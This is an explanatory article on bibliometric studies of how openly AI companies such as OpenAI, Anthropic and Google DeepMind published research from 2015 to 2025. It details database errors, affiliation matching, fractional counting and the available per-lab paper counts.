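# How openly AI companies published their research, 2015–2025: the bibliometric evidence

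## What would it mean for an AI lab to publish openly, and what can papers show?

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research through its publications, including how many there are, who wrote them, where they appeared and how often other researchers cited them. It gives outsiders a way to check the common complaint that the companies building the most advanced AI systems once shared their work and have largely stopped. In this field, a "lab" is a company, or a research division of one, that develops AI systems and employs researchers. Much AI research now happens inside labs. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in any given year. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in private companies, up from 20% two decades before. Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*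 that Thompson and Ahmed think academics lack the computing power to build such systems themselves, so what a company doesn't publish is hard for anyone else to work out.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit in December 2015 and said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". On an early page about its mission, it said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected one day to need formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. A lab can keep a promise to publish for one kind of output, such as papers, and break it for another, such as code.

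### Where AI research appears

Many AI papers first appear as preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before peer review, usually on a free archive called arXiv. Its moderators check that a submission is self-contained research in the right category, but they do not peer-review it. Its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, so an essay on AI policy can be missing from arXiv for reasons unrelated to its authors' openness.

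Authors who want peer review then submit to a conference. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). About three reviewers read and score each paper, the authors reply, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, recommends a decision. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, 5,290 acceptances (24.52%) and more than 20,000 reviewers.

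Conference acceptance depends a good deal on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of submissions. Each time, only about half of one committee's choices also got past the other (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026). A lab with ten accepted papers might keep only five in a rerun, but it would probably gain a few that had been rejected the first time, so its total would change less than its list of titles. Even so, a small lab's conference count for a single year is weak evidence.

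Computer scientists publish their main work at peer-reviewed conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences treat a conference talk as a preliminary to a journal article. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a Computing Research Association statement, calls conferences the discipline's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". Ernst (2006), in *Choosing a venue*, says that a journal can take years to print a paper, or even to return the reviews, while a conference takes a few months. He adds that conferences are more selective and more widely read. In his account, their prestige began as a historical accident and has reinforced itself since, because the best researchers send their work to the most prestigious venues. A study that counted only journal articles would miss most of what AI researchers regard as their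 output.

Companies need the prestige of top conferences less than academics do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact (2025)* concludes that these conferences have become less vital to large technology companies seeking citations and visibility. The evidence is about citations, so it helps show what a company gains from a conference paper, but not what its researchers would like to do.

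Labs have three other routes, none of which involves referees:

- A technical report is a company's own account of a model. OpenAI described GPT-4 in one in 2023. Much of the research from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek comes out in reports that do not wait for peer review, as Su, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Rejoinder* (2026). Several of them have helped to run ICML, though they put no number on the claim.
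- A system card is a company's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which it issues with the release. A reader can learn a great deal from one about how a model behaves without learning how the company built it.
- A company research blog carries shorter or earlier work. In OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, the company compares the blog to a lab notebook, meant for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". By its own account some of this work would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

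Conference records contain none of this material. A lab that moved its best work from NeurIPS to its own website would appear in those records to be publishing less, although anyone could still read the work. The work would, however, no longer go through outside review.

### Five things openness can mean

People who call a lab "open" or "closed" may have any of five things in mind, and each has its own measure.

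| Meaning of openness | Usual measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lab publishes | Papers per year | Research the lab did and kept to itself |
| Who publishes, and where | Authors' affiliations (the institutions they name on a paper); the lab's presence at conferences | Work released by other routes |
| How fully | Methods specification: how much of what is needed to repeat the work the authors state | Work the lab never wrote up |
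| With what materials | Release of code, data and model weights | Whether the materials are complete enough to use |
| How soon | Delay between finishing the work and publishing it | The finishing date, in most cases |

Anyone with a catalogue of publications can count a lab's papers, as accurately as the catalogue allows. The great weakness of these counts is that outsiders can't compare them with how much the lab discovered, so a fall from 200 papers to 100 could mean more secrecy, less research, or a shift of staff from research to products. A lab's share of conference papers can also fall simply because the conferences grow. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A lab with fifty papers in both years would have dropped from about 4% of the total to 0.4%.

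Measuring how fully researchers report their work requires reading their papers. Coakley and colleagues had a language model read 56,800 papers and answer seven yes-or-no questions about each. The questions covered whether the researchers shared their code, used a dataset that others can obtain, stated how they divided it between training and testing, outlined the algorithm, and specified the hardware, the software versions and the settings of the experiment. Each "yes" removes one obstacle for a team that wants to repeat the work. The answers are coarse, since a fragment of code earns the same mark as a complete and well-documented repository. The score also combines two kinds of openness, sharing materials (code and data) and describing the work (the other items).

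Weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are the most valuable of the materials because anyone who can download them can run and adapt the model without the company's help. A company that releases weights may still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on users. Among the companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all 13.

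Delay is the hardest of the five to measure, because labs seldom announce when they finished a piece of work. Occasionally they do give a date. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) said that the underlying series of models had finished training early that year, so the interval was most of a year. Delay can also distort the other measures. If a lab that produces 80 papers a year starts to hold each one back for six months, its annual count falls to 40 in the first year and returns to 80 in the next, even though every paper is still delayed.

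A lab can publish more papers, and score higher on openness on average, while disclosing much less about its main model. In its first year, a hypothetical lab publishes 40 papers. One describes its main model almost completely and scores six out of seven on a checklist like the one above; the other 39 average four. Five years later the lab publishes 100 papers. Ninety-nine are on side topics, with code attached, and average five. The other is a technical report on the main model, which scores one because it gives a page of test results and nothing on data, size or training. The lab's output has risen by 150% and its average score has risen from 4.05 to 4.96, but it now discloses almost nothing about the system that its customers use and its rivals would like to copy. A study that covers only conference papers would miss the technical report and put the later average at five.

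The real data contain a somewhat similar pattern. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with at least one company author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. From 2018 onwards, however, company papers tended to be better documented than academic papers, reversing the earlier pattern. Over the whole decade, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the reversal should be treated with some caution. The researchers suggest that companies may now send to conferences mainly work that no longer gives them an edge, which they can document well without losing anything. If they are right, companies could be documenting their published papers well while becoming more secretive about everything else. An average over published papers cannot show whether this is happening.

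### The labs, 2015 to 2025

The main companies differ widely in age and size. Google had two large labs for most of the decade: Google Brain, which was part of Google Research, and DeepMind, which was founded in 2010 and had considerable independence from the parent company, Alphabet. Meta's Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR) started in 2013. *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023) restated Meta's commitment to sharing papers, code and models. Microsoft has published on AI for longer than any of the newer labs has existed.

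OpenAI joined them in December 2015. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and competitors were free to use it. OpenAI and Microsoft announced a partnership in 2019. Anthropic, whose staff included many former OpenAI employees, followed in early 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and turned language models into a mass-market product. On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it had been formed from DeepMind and the Brain team to work faster on both research and products. Anyone who charts either of the old labs by name will see its line end around that date solely because of this reorganisation.

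*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) draws on 66,175 AI publications by leading companies, dated from 2010 to mid-2023, in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and the most total citations, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. OpenAI was therefore important despite publishing fewer papers, and a few papers from such a lab can matter more than hundreds from a larger one. Anthropic was too new to include in the publication figures.

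Chinese companies published many papers, with Huawei ranking fourth by number and Tencent sixth. Their papers drew far fewer citations per author than Google's or Microsoft's, except for those of the computer-vision company SenseTime. Cottier and colleagues caution that much Chinese research appears in venues that OpenAlex doesn't cover, so a Chinese lab's low figures may be due as much to gaps in OpenAlex as to the lab's research.

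### Capabilities research and safety research

A lab might publish one part of its research and keep another private. Most observers are interested in the division between capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able or cheaper to build, and safety research, which aims to find or reduce harm from them. A company has commercial reasons to keep its capabilities research private, but fewer reasons to withhold safety research and some reasons to advertise it.

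Both definitions depend on the work's purpose, which is often hard to judge from a title or abstract. Many projects also serve both purposes. Training from human feedback is the standard example. In OpenAI's description of ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and the company used the rankings to train a second model, a "reward model", to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds towards replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI credited the technique with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, which makes it safety research. The technique also turned a text predictor into a product that people wanted to use, and Cottier and colleagues list OpenAI's main paper on it among the company's key innovations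 in language models, alongside work that would not be classed as safety research.

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model, raises the same difficulty. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, it described interpretability and the closer use of human feedback as safety research. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Interpretability can count as safety research because people who can inspect a model's workings have a better chance of catching a dangerous fault before release. But an engineer who learns why a model fails can also use that knowledge to make the next one stronger.

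Company definitions don't settle which papers count as safety research. OpenAI's research blog describes safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which is broad enough to cover both a content filter and a study of human extinction. Researchers who count safety papers have to choose a narrower definition, and their choice can determine the result. Suppose that 10 of the invented lab's 100 papers deal with plain hazards, such as misuse by criminals, and another 15 with human feedback or interpretability. Safety is then 10% of its output under a strict definition and 25% under a broad one. The definition can also affect the trend. If a borderline subject became popular after ChatGPT, the safety share would rise under the broad definition and fall under the strict one.

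## How are a lab's papers counted, and how do the counts go wrong?

A figure such as "163 papers from OpenAI" depends on several choices. Researchers pick a database and a list of labs, match the affiliations on papers to those labs, filter by subject, remove duplicates and divide the credit for joint work. To calculate a share or a rate, they also need a denominator. A mistake at any step affects the total, and correcting just one step doubled OpenAI's.

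Cottier and colleagues published an unusually full account of the errors they found while counting papers from 23 companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made different choices at almost every step. Their paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compares five AI companies with six American universities, using generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025.

### Choosing a database and a list of labs

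Scopus, a commercial database, concentrates on peer-reviewed journal articles, which makes it a poor fit for AI research. For *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) therefore used Microsoft Academic Graph, a free catalogue that also included conference proceedings. It held more than 260 million publications, including nearly 27 million in computer science. Microsoft stopped adding to it in 2021, and OpenAlex, which built on its data, has become the usual free alternative.

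Databases also disagree about citations. Cottier and colleagues matched 42,255 of their papers to Semantic Scholar, another free catalogue, which reported 1.9 times as many citations on average as OpenAlex. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, against about 2 for Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAlex missed citations or Semantic Scholar counted too many. Adjusting for the difference would not change their ranking, because it would only put OpenAI and DeepMind further ahead. The size of the lead is much less certain. In OpenAlex, the average OpenAI paper had 125 citations and the average Google paper had 43, a ratio of about three to one. Applying Semantic Scholar's ratios would make it nearly six to one.

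Researchers who distrust databases can take affiliations from the papers themselves. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that databases omitted or misrecorded papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, so they downloaded 20,549 PDFs from the conferences' websites. Software extracted 25,581 distinct affiliation strings and matched 22,408 of them to known institutions with high confidence. Three automatic tests then classified the remaining institutions as companies or non-companies. When the results conflicted, four people looked the institution up, settling 1,842 cases in about 35 hours. This is a modest amount of work for two conferences, but the method misses anything a lab publishes elsewhere.

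Researchers also need a rule for choosing which labs to include. Cottier and colleagues ranked companies by combining citations to their papers among the 100,000 most-cited AI works with the number of notable AI systems they had built. They kept the top 25, then dropped two that made the list only because of a single outlier. Ranking by citations alone would have excluded OpenAI, which was small, and ranking by systems alone would have excluded SenseTime, which publicised few of its systems.

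A company's count also depends on whether its branches are merged. OpenAlex lists branches as separate institutions, such as "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)". Cottier and colleagues merged them, partly because the branch labels were unreliable. For example, one paper by a researcher at Facebook AI Research was labelled "Meta (Israel)". Merging can change a ranking. Yamauchi and Katsurai ranked companies by the number of papers written jointly with academics, and kept Microsoft Research Asia separate from the rest of Microsoft. Microsoft Research Asia came first with 612 papers, followed by Alibaba with 544 and the other Microsoft researchers with 407. A combined Microsoft would have up to 1,019, nearly twice Alibaba's total.

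Google's papers are awkward to count because studies treat DeepMind differently. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate from Google's other labs throughout. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind as "Google DeepMind" for the whole period, although the merger happened only in 2023. A 2021 Google Brain paper therefore counts for Google in the first study and for Google DeepMind in the second.

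Studies that compare industry with academia must also sort institutions by type, usually using a registry. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted organisations listed as "company" as industry and all others as academic. Under that rule, a lab listed as a non-profit, which OpenAI was at its founding, would count as academic. Färber and Tampakis compared companies only with degree-granting institutions, so they would leave such a lab out of their data.

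### Matching affiliations to labs

Authors write their employers' names in many ways. The University of British Columbia appears in almost 200,000 different text strings, which include departments, addresses, translations and misspellings, according to OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*. Software compares each string with the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a free list of institutions and their identifiers, and attaches the identifier that seems to fit.

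For most universities, OpenAlex puts the precision of this matching above 98% and its recall above 90%, meaning that fewer than 2% of the links it makes are wrong and it misses fewer than 10% of the links it should make. The matching is less accurate for companies, because many have too few publications to train the software and their names are often short and made of common words. For example, a firm called Optical Sciences received credit for papers from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona.

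A database can miss the link between a paper and an institution because the paper's record has no affiliation text or because the software fails to recognise the text. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) separates these causes and finds that missing text was a prominent reason OpenAlex lacked links that Scopus had.

Both problems affected the count of OpenAI's papers. The OpenAlex record for its 2020 paper on GPT-3, among the most influential in the field, at first didn't mention OpenAI. Many other records did include the name, but the software failed to match it to the company. When Cottier and colleagues searched the affiliation text for "openai" or "open ai", they found 236 works, of which OpenAlex had labelled only 81, about a third, as OpenAI's. For DeepMind, it had labelled 801 of 1,182, about two thirds.

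They corrected OpenAI's record by hand. They collected the titles on the company's research page, found the corresponding works in OpenAlex, and added the OpenAI label to every author whose affiliation text named the company or who appeared as an OpenAI employee on another paper. This added 82 works, for a total of 163. OpenAI's citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, which moved it up only one place in the ranking. Its average number of authors per year rose proportionally more, from 16 to 31, so its citations per author per year fell from 163 (matching the number of works by coincidence) to 96.

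Only OpenAI received this treatment. The choice was reasonable because OpenAI had the largest relative gap and the fewest papers, but DeepMind's gap was larger in absolute terms, at 381 works to OpenAI's 155. The published totals probably understate DeepMind's output more than OpenAI's.

Matching errors can add papers as well as lose them. AlexNet was the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, and the original paper listed no company affiliations. By the time a journal reprinted it in 2017, co-author Ilya Sutskever had moved to OpenAI, and OpenAlex credited the reprint to OpenAI. It also swapped two authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. The reprint had 18,199 citations, enough to dominate the citation count of a lab with so few papers, and Cottier and colleagues deleted it.

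They also found a systematic error in SenseTime's record. OpenAlex had listed the company's papers under "Group Sense", and about 98% of the works with that label had some form of "SenseTime" in the affiliation text. Renaming the label fixed the error.

Researchers estimated how many papers OpenAlex had wrongly credited to companies by checking whether the affiliation text contained words they would expect for each company. On average, 9% of a company's works failed this test, and Uber had the highest failure rate, at 22%. These figures are upper limits on the share wrongly credited. Most of the works that failed had no affiliation text to check, and in the three such cases that the researchers looked up, the label was correct. In other cases the word list missed a valid affiliation, such as "T.J. Watson Research Center" written without IBM's name.

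Errors of this sort are common throughout OpenAlex. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the catalogue, describes a record in which the software mixed the author's affiliation with organisations from the funding section and an unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. In an online discussion opened by McCurley (2025), *bad data quality for affiliations*, another user, Euan Adie, reported that OpenAlex had correct affiliations for about 80% of the articles in test sets, that most of the rest lacked data, and that commercial databases did about as well.

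Counts of authors are less reliable than counts of papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of arXiv papers, checked 20 randomly chosen OpenAlex author records and found errors in nine, mostly because OpenAlex had merged a junior researcher with a senior one with a similar name. Cottier and colleagues found the opposite error, one person with several records. They removed authors who shared an exact name, company and year with another, which excluded about 2% of all authors and between 3% and 6% of those at Chinese companies. Some of the removed authors may have been different people with the same name.

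### Filtering by subject and removing duplicates

Large companies publish on chemistry, chip design and economics as well as AI, so researchers counting their AI papers need a filter. Cottier and colleagues kept works that OpenAlex had tagged "Artificial Intelligence" or "Machine Learning". To test how many relevant papers this missed, they searched their data for 128 company papers describing known machine-learning systems and found 125, a miss rate of 2.3%. They expect the true rate to be higher, because famous papers tend to have better records. To check for papers wrongly included, they compared their 100 most-cited works with a more strictly filtered collection. It lacked 39 of them, but on inspection only four of those seemed doubtful as AI research, including a paper on SciPy, a general software library for scientific computing.

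Strauss and colleagues selected papers by words instead of tags, keeping those whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "LLM", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". A word filter is easy to repeat, but its counts depend on which terms are in common use. As more researchers built on language models and said so in their abstracts, more of a lab's papers would pass the filter, even if the lab published no more than before. A DeepMind paper on robotics or game-playing would pass only if its title or abstract used one of the terms.

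The same work may also be counted more than once, because arXiv, conference proceedings and a university's server can each have a separate record of it. When Cottier and colleagues ignored punctuation and spacing, about 14% of the works on their initial list had the same title as another. They kept the version with the most citations. Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version, which can move a paper into a later year if the conference took place the year after the preprint.

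Matching papers by title fails when a title changes. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, the basis for ChatGPT's method. The paper had about 13,000 citations when they compiled the data, but they had only an earlier version under another title, with no citations attached. Including those citations would have raised their OpenAI total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

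A better method is now available for arXiv papers. COMET (2025), a project to improve open research records, released a list of 738,474 preprints matched to their published versions, with a confidence score for each match. Researchers still have to decide which version to keep, and the rule can be arbitrary. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, merges several catalogues into one. According to its *Documentation*, when the catalogues name different venues for the same article, it uses the one that comes last alphabetically, so a paper listed under both "AAAI" and "arXiv" would be recorded as an arXiv paper.

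### Dividing the credit

Full counting gives every institution on a paper credit for one whole paper. Fractional counting gives each institution its share of the authors. For a given lab:

*fractional count = sum over all papers of (authors from the lab ÷ all authors)*

A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, adds 1 to OpenAI's full count and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 to its fractional count. If the other two work at Stanford, the full counts of the two institutions add up to two papers where only one exists, while the fractional counts add up to one. Citations follow the same rule, so if the paper has 40 citations, each institution receives 40 under full counting and 20 under fractional counting. Over several papers the two methods can drift far apart:

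| Paper | Authors | From OpenAI | Full count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 1.6 |

Full counting shows how many papers a lab contributed to, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work its staff did. The choice of method can create or hide a trend. For example, a lab might publish 100 papers every year while its researchers' average share of each paper's authors falls from 80% to 50% because they work more with universities. Its full count would stay at 100, but its fractional count would fall from 80 to 50.

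Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting because computer science papers can have dozens of authors from many institutions. The companies they studied had 2,540 papers under full counting and 1,527 under fractional counting, a fall of 40%. The universities' count fell by 48%, from 6,899 to 3,578, so fractional counting slightly favoured the companies.

Authors with two employers complicate the count. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, preferring one they were tracking, so a University of Toronto professor who also worked part-time at Google would count entirely as Google's. This rule avoids counting anyone twice, but it gives the tracked institutions too much credit.

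Cottier and colleagues used full counting and argued that it hardly affected their results, since only 3.6% of their papers involved more than one of the selected companies. With so little overlap, full counting should barely distort comparisons between companies, but it still ignores university co-authors' share of the credit.

They counted only citations from a paper's year of publication and the three years after it, because older papers have had longer to collect them. The data ended in June 2023, before that period was over for papers published from 2020 onwards, so the totals for those papers are too low. The choice of limit mattered little for the leaders. The top five companies stayed the same with a limit of one year after publication, and the top six stayed the same with no limit, although Tencent then fell from seventh to ninth and Baidu rose from thirteenth to eleventh.

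### Choosing a denominator

A lab's share of all AI papers depends on how many of those papers have a known affiliation. OECD notes on AI publication data put the figure for OpenAlex at about 51%. The OECD had earlier given the same figure for Microsoft Academic Graph, so it may have carried the number over without measuring again. Either way, enough affiliations are missing to affect the share. If 600 of 1,000 papers have known affiliations and 60 of those name a company, the company share is 6% of all papers or 10% of those with known affiliations.

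The second figure is usually better, because a missing affiliation is not evidence that a paper's authors were academics. Poleg uses this method in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, an online chart whose notes warn that missing or revised affiliations can change the shares for past years. The method works only if affiliations go missing evenly. If they disappear mainly from journals, where academics publish more than companies do, the company share will rise even though nobody has changed how they publish.

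Citations per author can show how influential a lab's published work is, but the measure reveals almost nothing about secrecy. Cottier and colleagues' version includes only people who published in a given year, since no catalogue lists a company's other researchers. Suppose a lab employs 200 researchers and forbids half of them to publish. Its papers, citations and authors might all fall by half, which would leave citations per author unchanged.

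### Adding papers from company websites

OpenAlex listed no papers under Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues gathered their data in early 2025. They say OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and some of Anthropic's best-known work is on arXiv, so those papers were probably in the catalogue but not linked to the company. A study that relied on OpenAlex would have counted zero papers for one of the most important labs.

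They therefore collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly using an earlier dataset by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, and merged it with the OpenAlex records. They filled in missing abstracts from publishers' pages and took citation counts from Google Scholar. The merged dataset had 9,439 papers, of which they classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. After fractional counting, Anthropic had 62 papers and OpenAI had 64. Website data also include research that a lab published nowhere else, which could not be recovered by correcting affiliations.

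This fix introduces a new bias, however. For the two companies, Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts as well as papers, leaving out system cards, product promotions and posts that only duplicated a paper. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also have research blogs, but their posts were counted only if they appeared in OpenAlex. Delaney and colleagues had also collected data from DeepMind's website, but Strauss and colleagues chose not to use it. If two labs each published 50 papers and 40 substantial posts in a year, the one with its website in the data would have 90 items and the other 50.

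Two other choices widen the gap. Everything from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites counted as generative AI research, while work from the other companies had to pass the word filter. Fractional counting also favors blog posts, which are more likely than papers to have only in-house authors and so earn a full point. The bias affects trends as well as levels, because switching from papers to blog posts would reduce Microsoft's total but not OpenAI's.

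Meta's total in the same data looks too low. It had 64 papers to Google DeepMind's 969, a ratio of about one to fifteen. Cottier and colleagues found roughly one Meta paper for every three from Google and DeepMind. The studies cover different years and subjects, so some of the difference may be real. But Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex by each institution's ROR identifier, and a search that used the identifier for only one of Meta's several branches would miss papers filed under the others. They acknowledge that they did not collect papers from Meta's website and that their figures probably understate the companies' influence.

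### How OpenAlex has changed

Microsoft Academic Graph, one of OpenAlex's main sources, stopped taking new entries in May 2021. Cottier and colleagues found less data in OpenAlex for 2021 and markedly less for 2022. They used those years anyway because they mainly wanted to rank companies over the whole period, and their main conclusions also held for earlier years. A yearly chart of the same data will show publications falling just before ChatGPT appeared, when critics say the labs were becoming less open, but at least part of that fall is due to missing data in OpenAlex.

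OpenAlex has since improved its methods. In 2024 it began reading affiliations from the full text of papers (OpenAlex, *2024 in Review*). It later added a matching method from ROR and Crossref, the registry where most publishers deposit details of their articles (ROR, *Adoption News*). In November 2025 it replaced its whole system with a new one called Walden and added 190 million works, many of them datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025).

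Affiliation coverage in OpenAlex got worse before it improved. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined more than 13 million journal articles. Before Walden, 95% of articles from 2023 had an institution attached, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. After Walden, the figures were 84% and 54%. For 2025 articles in journals owned by Elsevier, the largest publisher, coverage was 6.3%. Jahn attributes the gaps to technical faults in OpenAlex and to some publishers not supplying affiliations to Crossref. AI labs publish little in such journals, so the direct effect on their counts is probably small, but this kind of uneven loss inflates a company share.

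In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared OpenAlex's records for 2018 to 2024 before and after the change. Works classed as coming from a conference fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, while those from repositories such as arXiv rose more than sixfold. Much of the fall may be relabelling, but a researcher who filtered for conference papers would still see a sharp drop.

OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the organisation has since restored 23.9 million missing affiliation strings, which gave about 20 million works their institutions back. It also fixed a fault that made searches by institution overlook affiliations after the first hundred authors. Silvia pointed out in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, a post on OpenAlex's user forum, that this penalised institutions whose staff tend to come late in the list. The fault could have hidden some labs' largest technical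 reports from these searches, since such reports can have hundreds of authors.

OpenAlex now lets paying members correct their own affiliations, and it had received 100,000 corrections by the spring of 2026. The members it names are universities and public bodies. If AI companies do not join, this will improve university records but not company records. None of these announcements gives error rates for OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI lab, so we do not know how much of the problem seen in 2023 and early 2025 remains.

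A catalogue's paper counts can change for past years as well as recent ones. Sterligov (2025), in *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, ran the same query three times for papers from 2020 by the Technical University of Munich. The query returned 14 papers for one journal in June 2025, 3 in early November and 14 again a few days later. Han (2026), in *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, found 7,951 works from 2024 by the University of Arizona in November 2025 and 9,492 in May 2026, 19% more. A trend is therefore reliable only if the counts for every year come from the same copy of the catalogue, and two studies that used copies from different dates may disagree for that reason alone.

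Researchers can now count a lab's arXiv papers without OpenAlex. COMET (2026) used a language model to extract the affiliations from about 2.8 million arXiv papers, nearly everything on the archive up to December 2025, and matched 75.8% of them to a ROR identifier. For the rest, researchers can search the original affiliation text for a name such as "Anthropic". The project left out about 10,000 papers that were too long for the model, which may include some of the labs' longest technical reports.

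### Papers written with AI

Even a perfect count measures effort only if a paper takes about as much work one year as the next. From 2025 on that is doubtful, because language models can draft the text, write the code and increasingly do part of the research. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, despite a new limit of five per author. These are submissions, not accepted papers, and few of them concern the labs' main systems, but AI can make papers easier to write in other fields too.

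Researchers cannot simply remove the AI-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* ran a commercial detector on arXiv computer science papers and flagged those that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Junior authors had more flagged papers than senior ones, but the study judged seniority by the same OpenAlex author records in which it had found many errors. Because this kind of detector responds to wording, it cannot distinguish a team that spent a year on experiments and had a model write them up from someone who produced the whole paper in an afternoon.

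When papers take less work to produce, a company could keep publishing 100 a year while putting much less of its research into them, so a steady count is weaker evidence that it is as open as before. A fall in the count becomes stronger evidence of a change in policy, because the lab would be publishing less even though publishing had become easier.

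## Did the labs publish fewer papers?

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that companies as a group posted more AI papers on arXiv every year from 2021 to 2025. There is much less evidence about individual labs. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, but three of the six universities in their data also had clear falls that year. Universities have no obvious commercial reason to publish less, so at least part of DeepMind's fall may come from gaps in the records.

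### Totals for each lab

Two studies cover several of the main labs. Cottier and colleagues counted 66,175 AI papers from 2010 to June 2023, and Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025.

| Lab | Cottier and colleagues, 2010 to mid-2023 | Strauss and colleagues, 2020 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In the top two, without DeepMind | 969, with DeepMind |
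| Microsoft | In the top two | 369 |
| Huawei | Fourth | Not covered |
| Tencent | Sixth | Not covered |
| Meta | About one paper for every three from Google and DeepMind | 64, probably too low |
| OpenAI | 163 | 64 |
| Anthropic | Too new to include | 62 |

The two studies' counts in the table can't be compared to show a trend. OpenAI's figure of 163 is a full count of its AI papers, while its figure of 64 is a fractional count of its generative AI papers alone. The studies' periods also overlap by more than three years. A single series from 2015 to 2025 would require recounting the papers under one set of rules.

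OpenAI and Anthropic had far fewer papers to cut than Microsoft or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 163 papers from its founding to June 2023 average about 22 a year, so it was never a prolific publisher. In the later data, its fractional count averages about 12 a year and Anthropic's about 15, against roughly 70 for Microsoft and 185 for Google DeepMind. If a lab with 12 papers a year delayed three of them until January, its annual count would fall by a quarter. Yearly changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore hard to interpret, even when the records are complete.

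The universities in the same data had far more papers than either company. Carnegie Mellon had 878, Stanford 828, MIT 607, the University of Washington 433, Berkeley 421 and New York University 411. Only Google DeepMind published more than Carnegie Mellon.

The available yearly evidence for Google consists of rankings. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers papers related to large language models at 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify these papers from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers. Google ranked first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also among the early leaders. By 2024, universities including Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Nanyang Technological University led the ranking.

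A lab can fall in the rankings while publishing more papers, because the field is growing so fast. Xia and colleagues found 3,854 relevant papers in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024, an increase of 84%. Google lost its lead because others' output grew faster, but this doesn't show whether Google published fewer papers.

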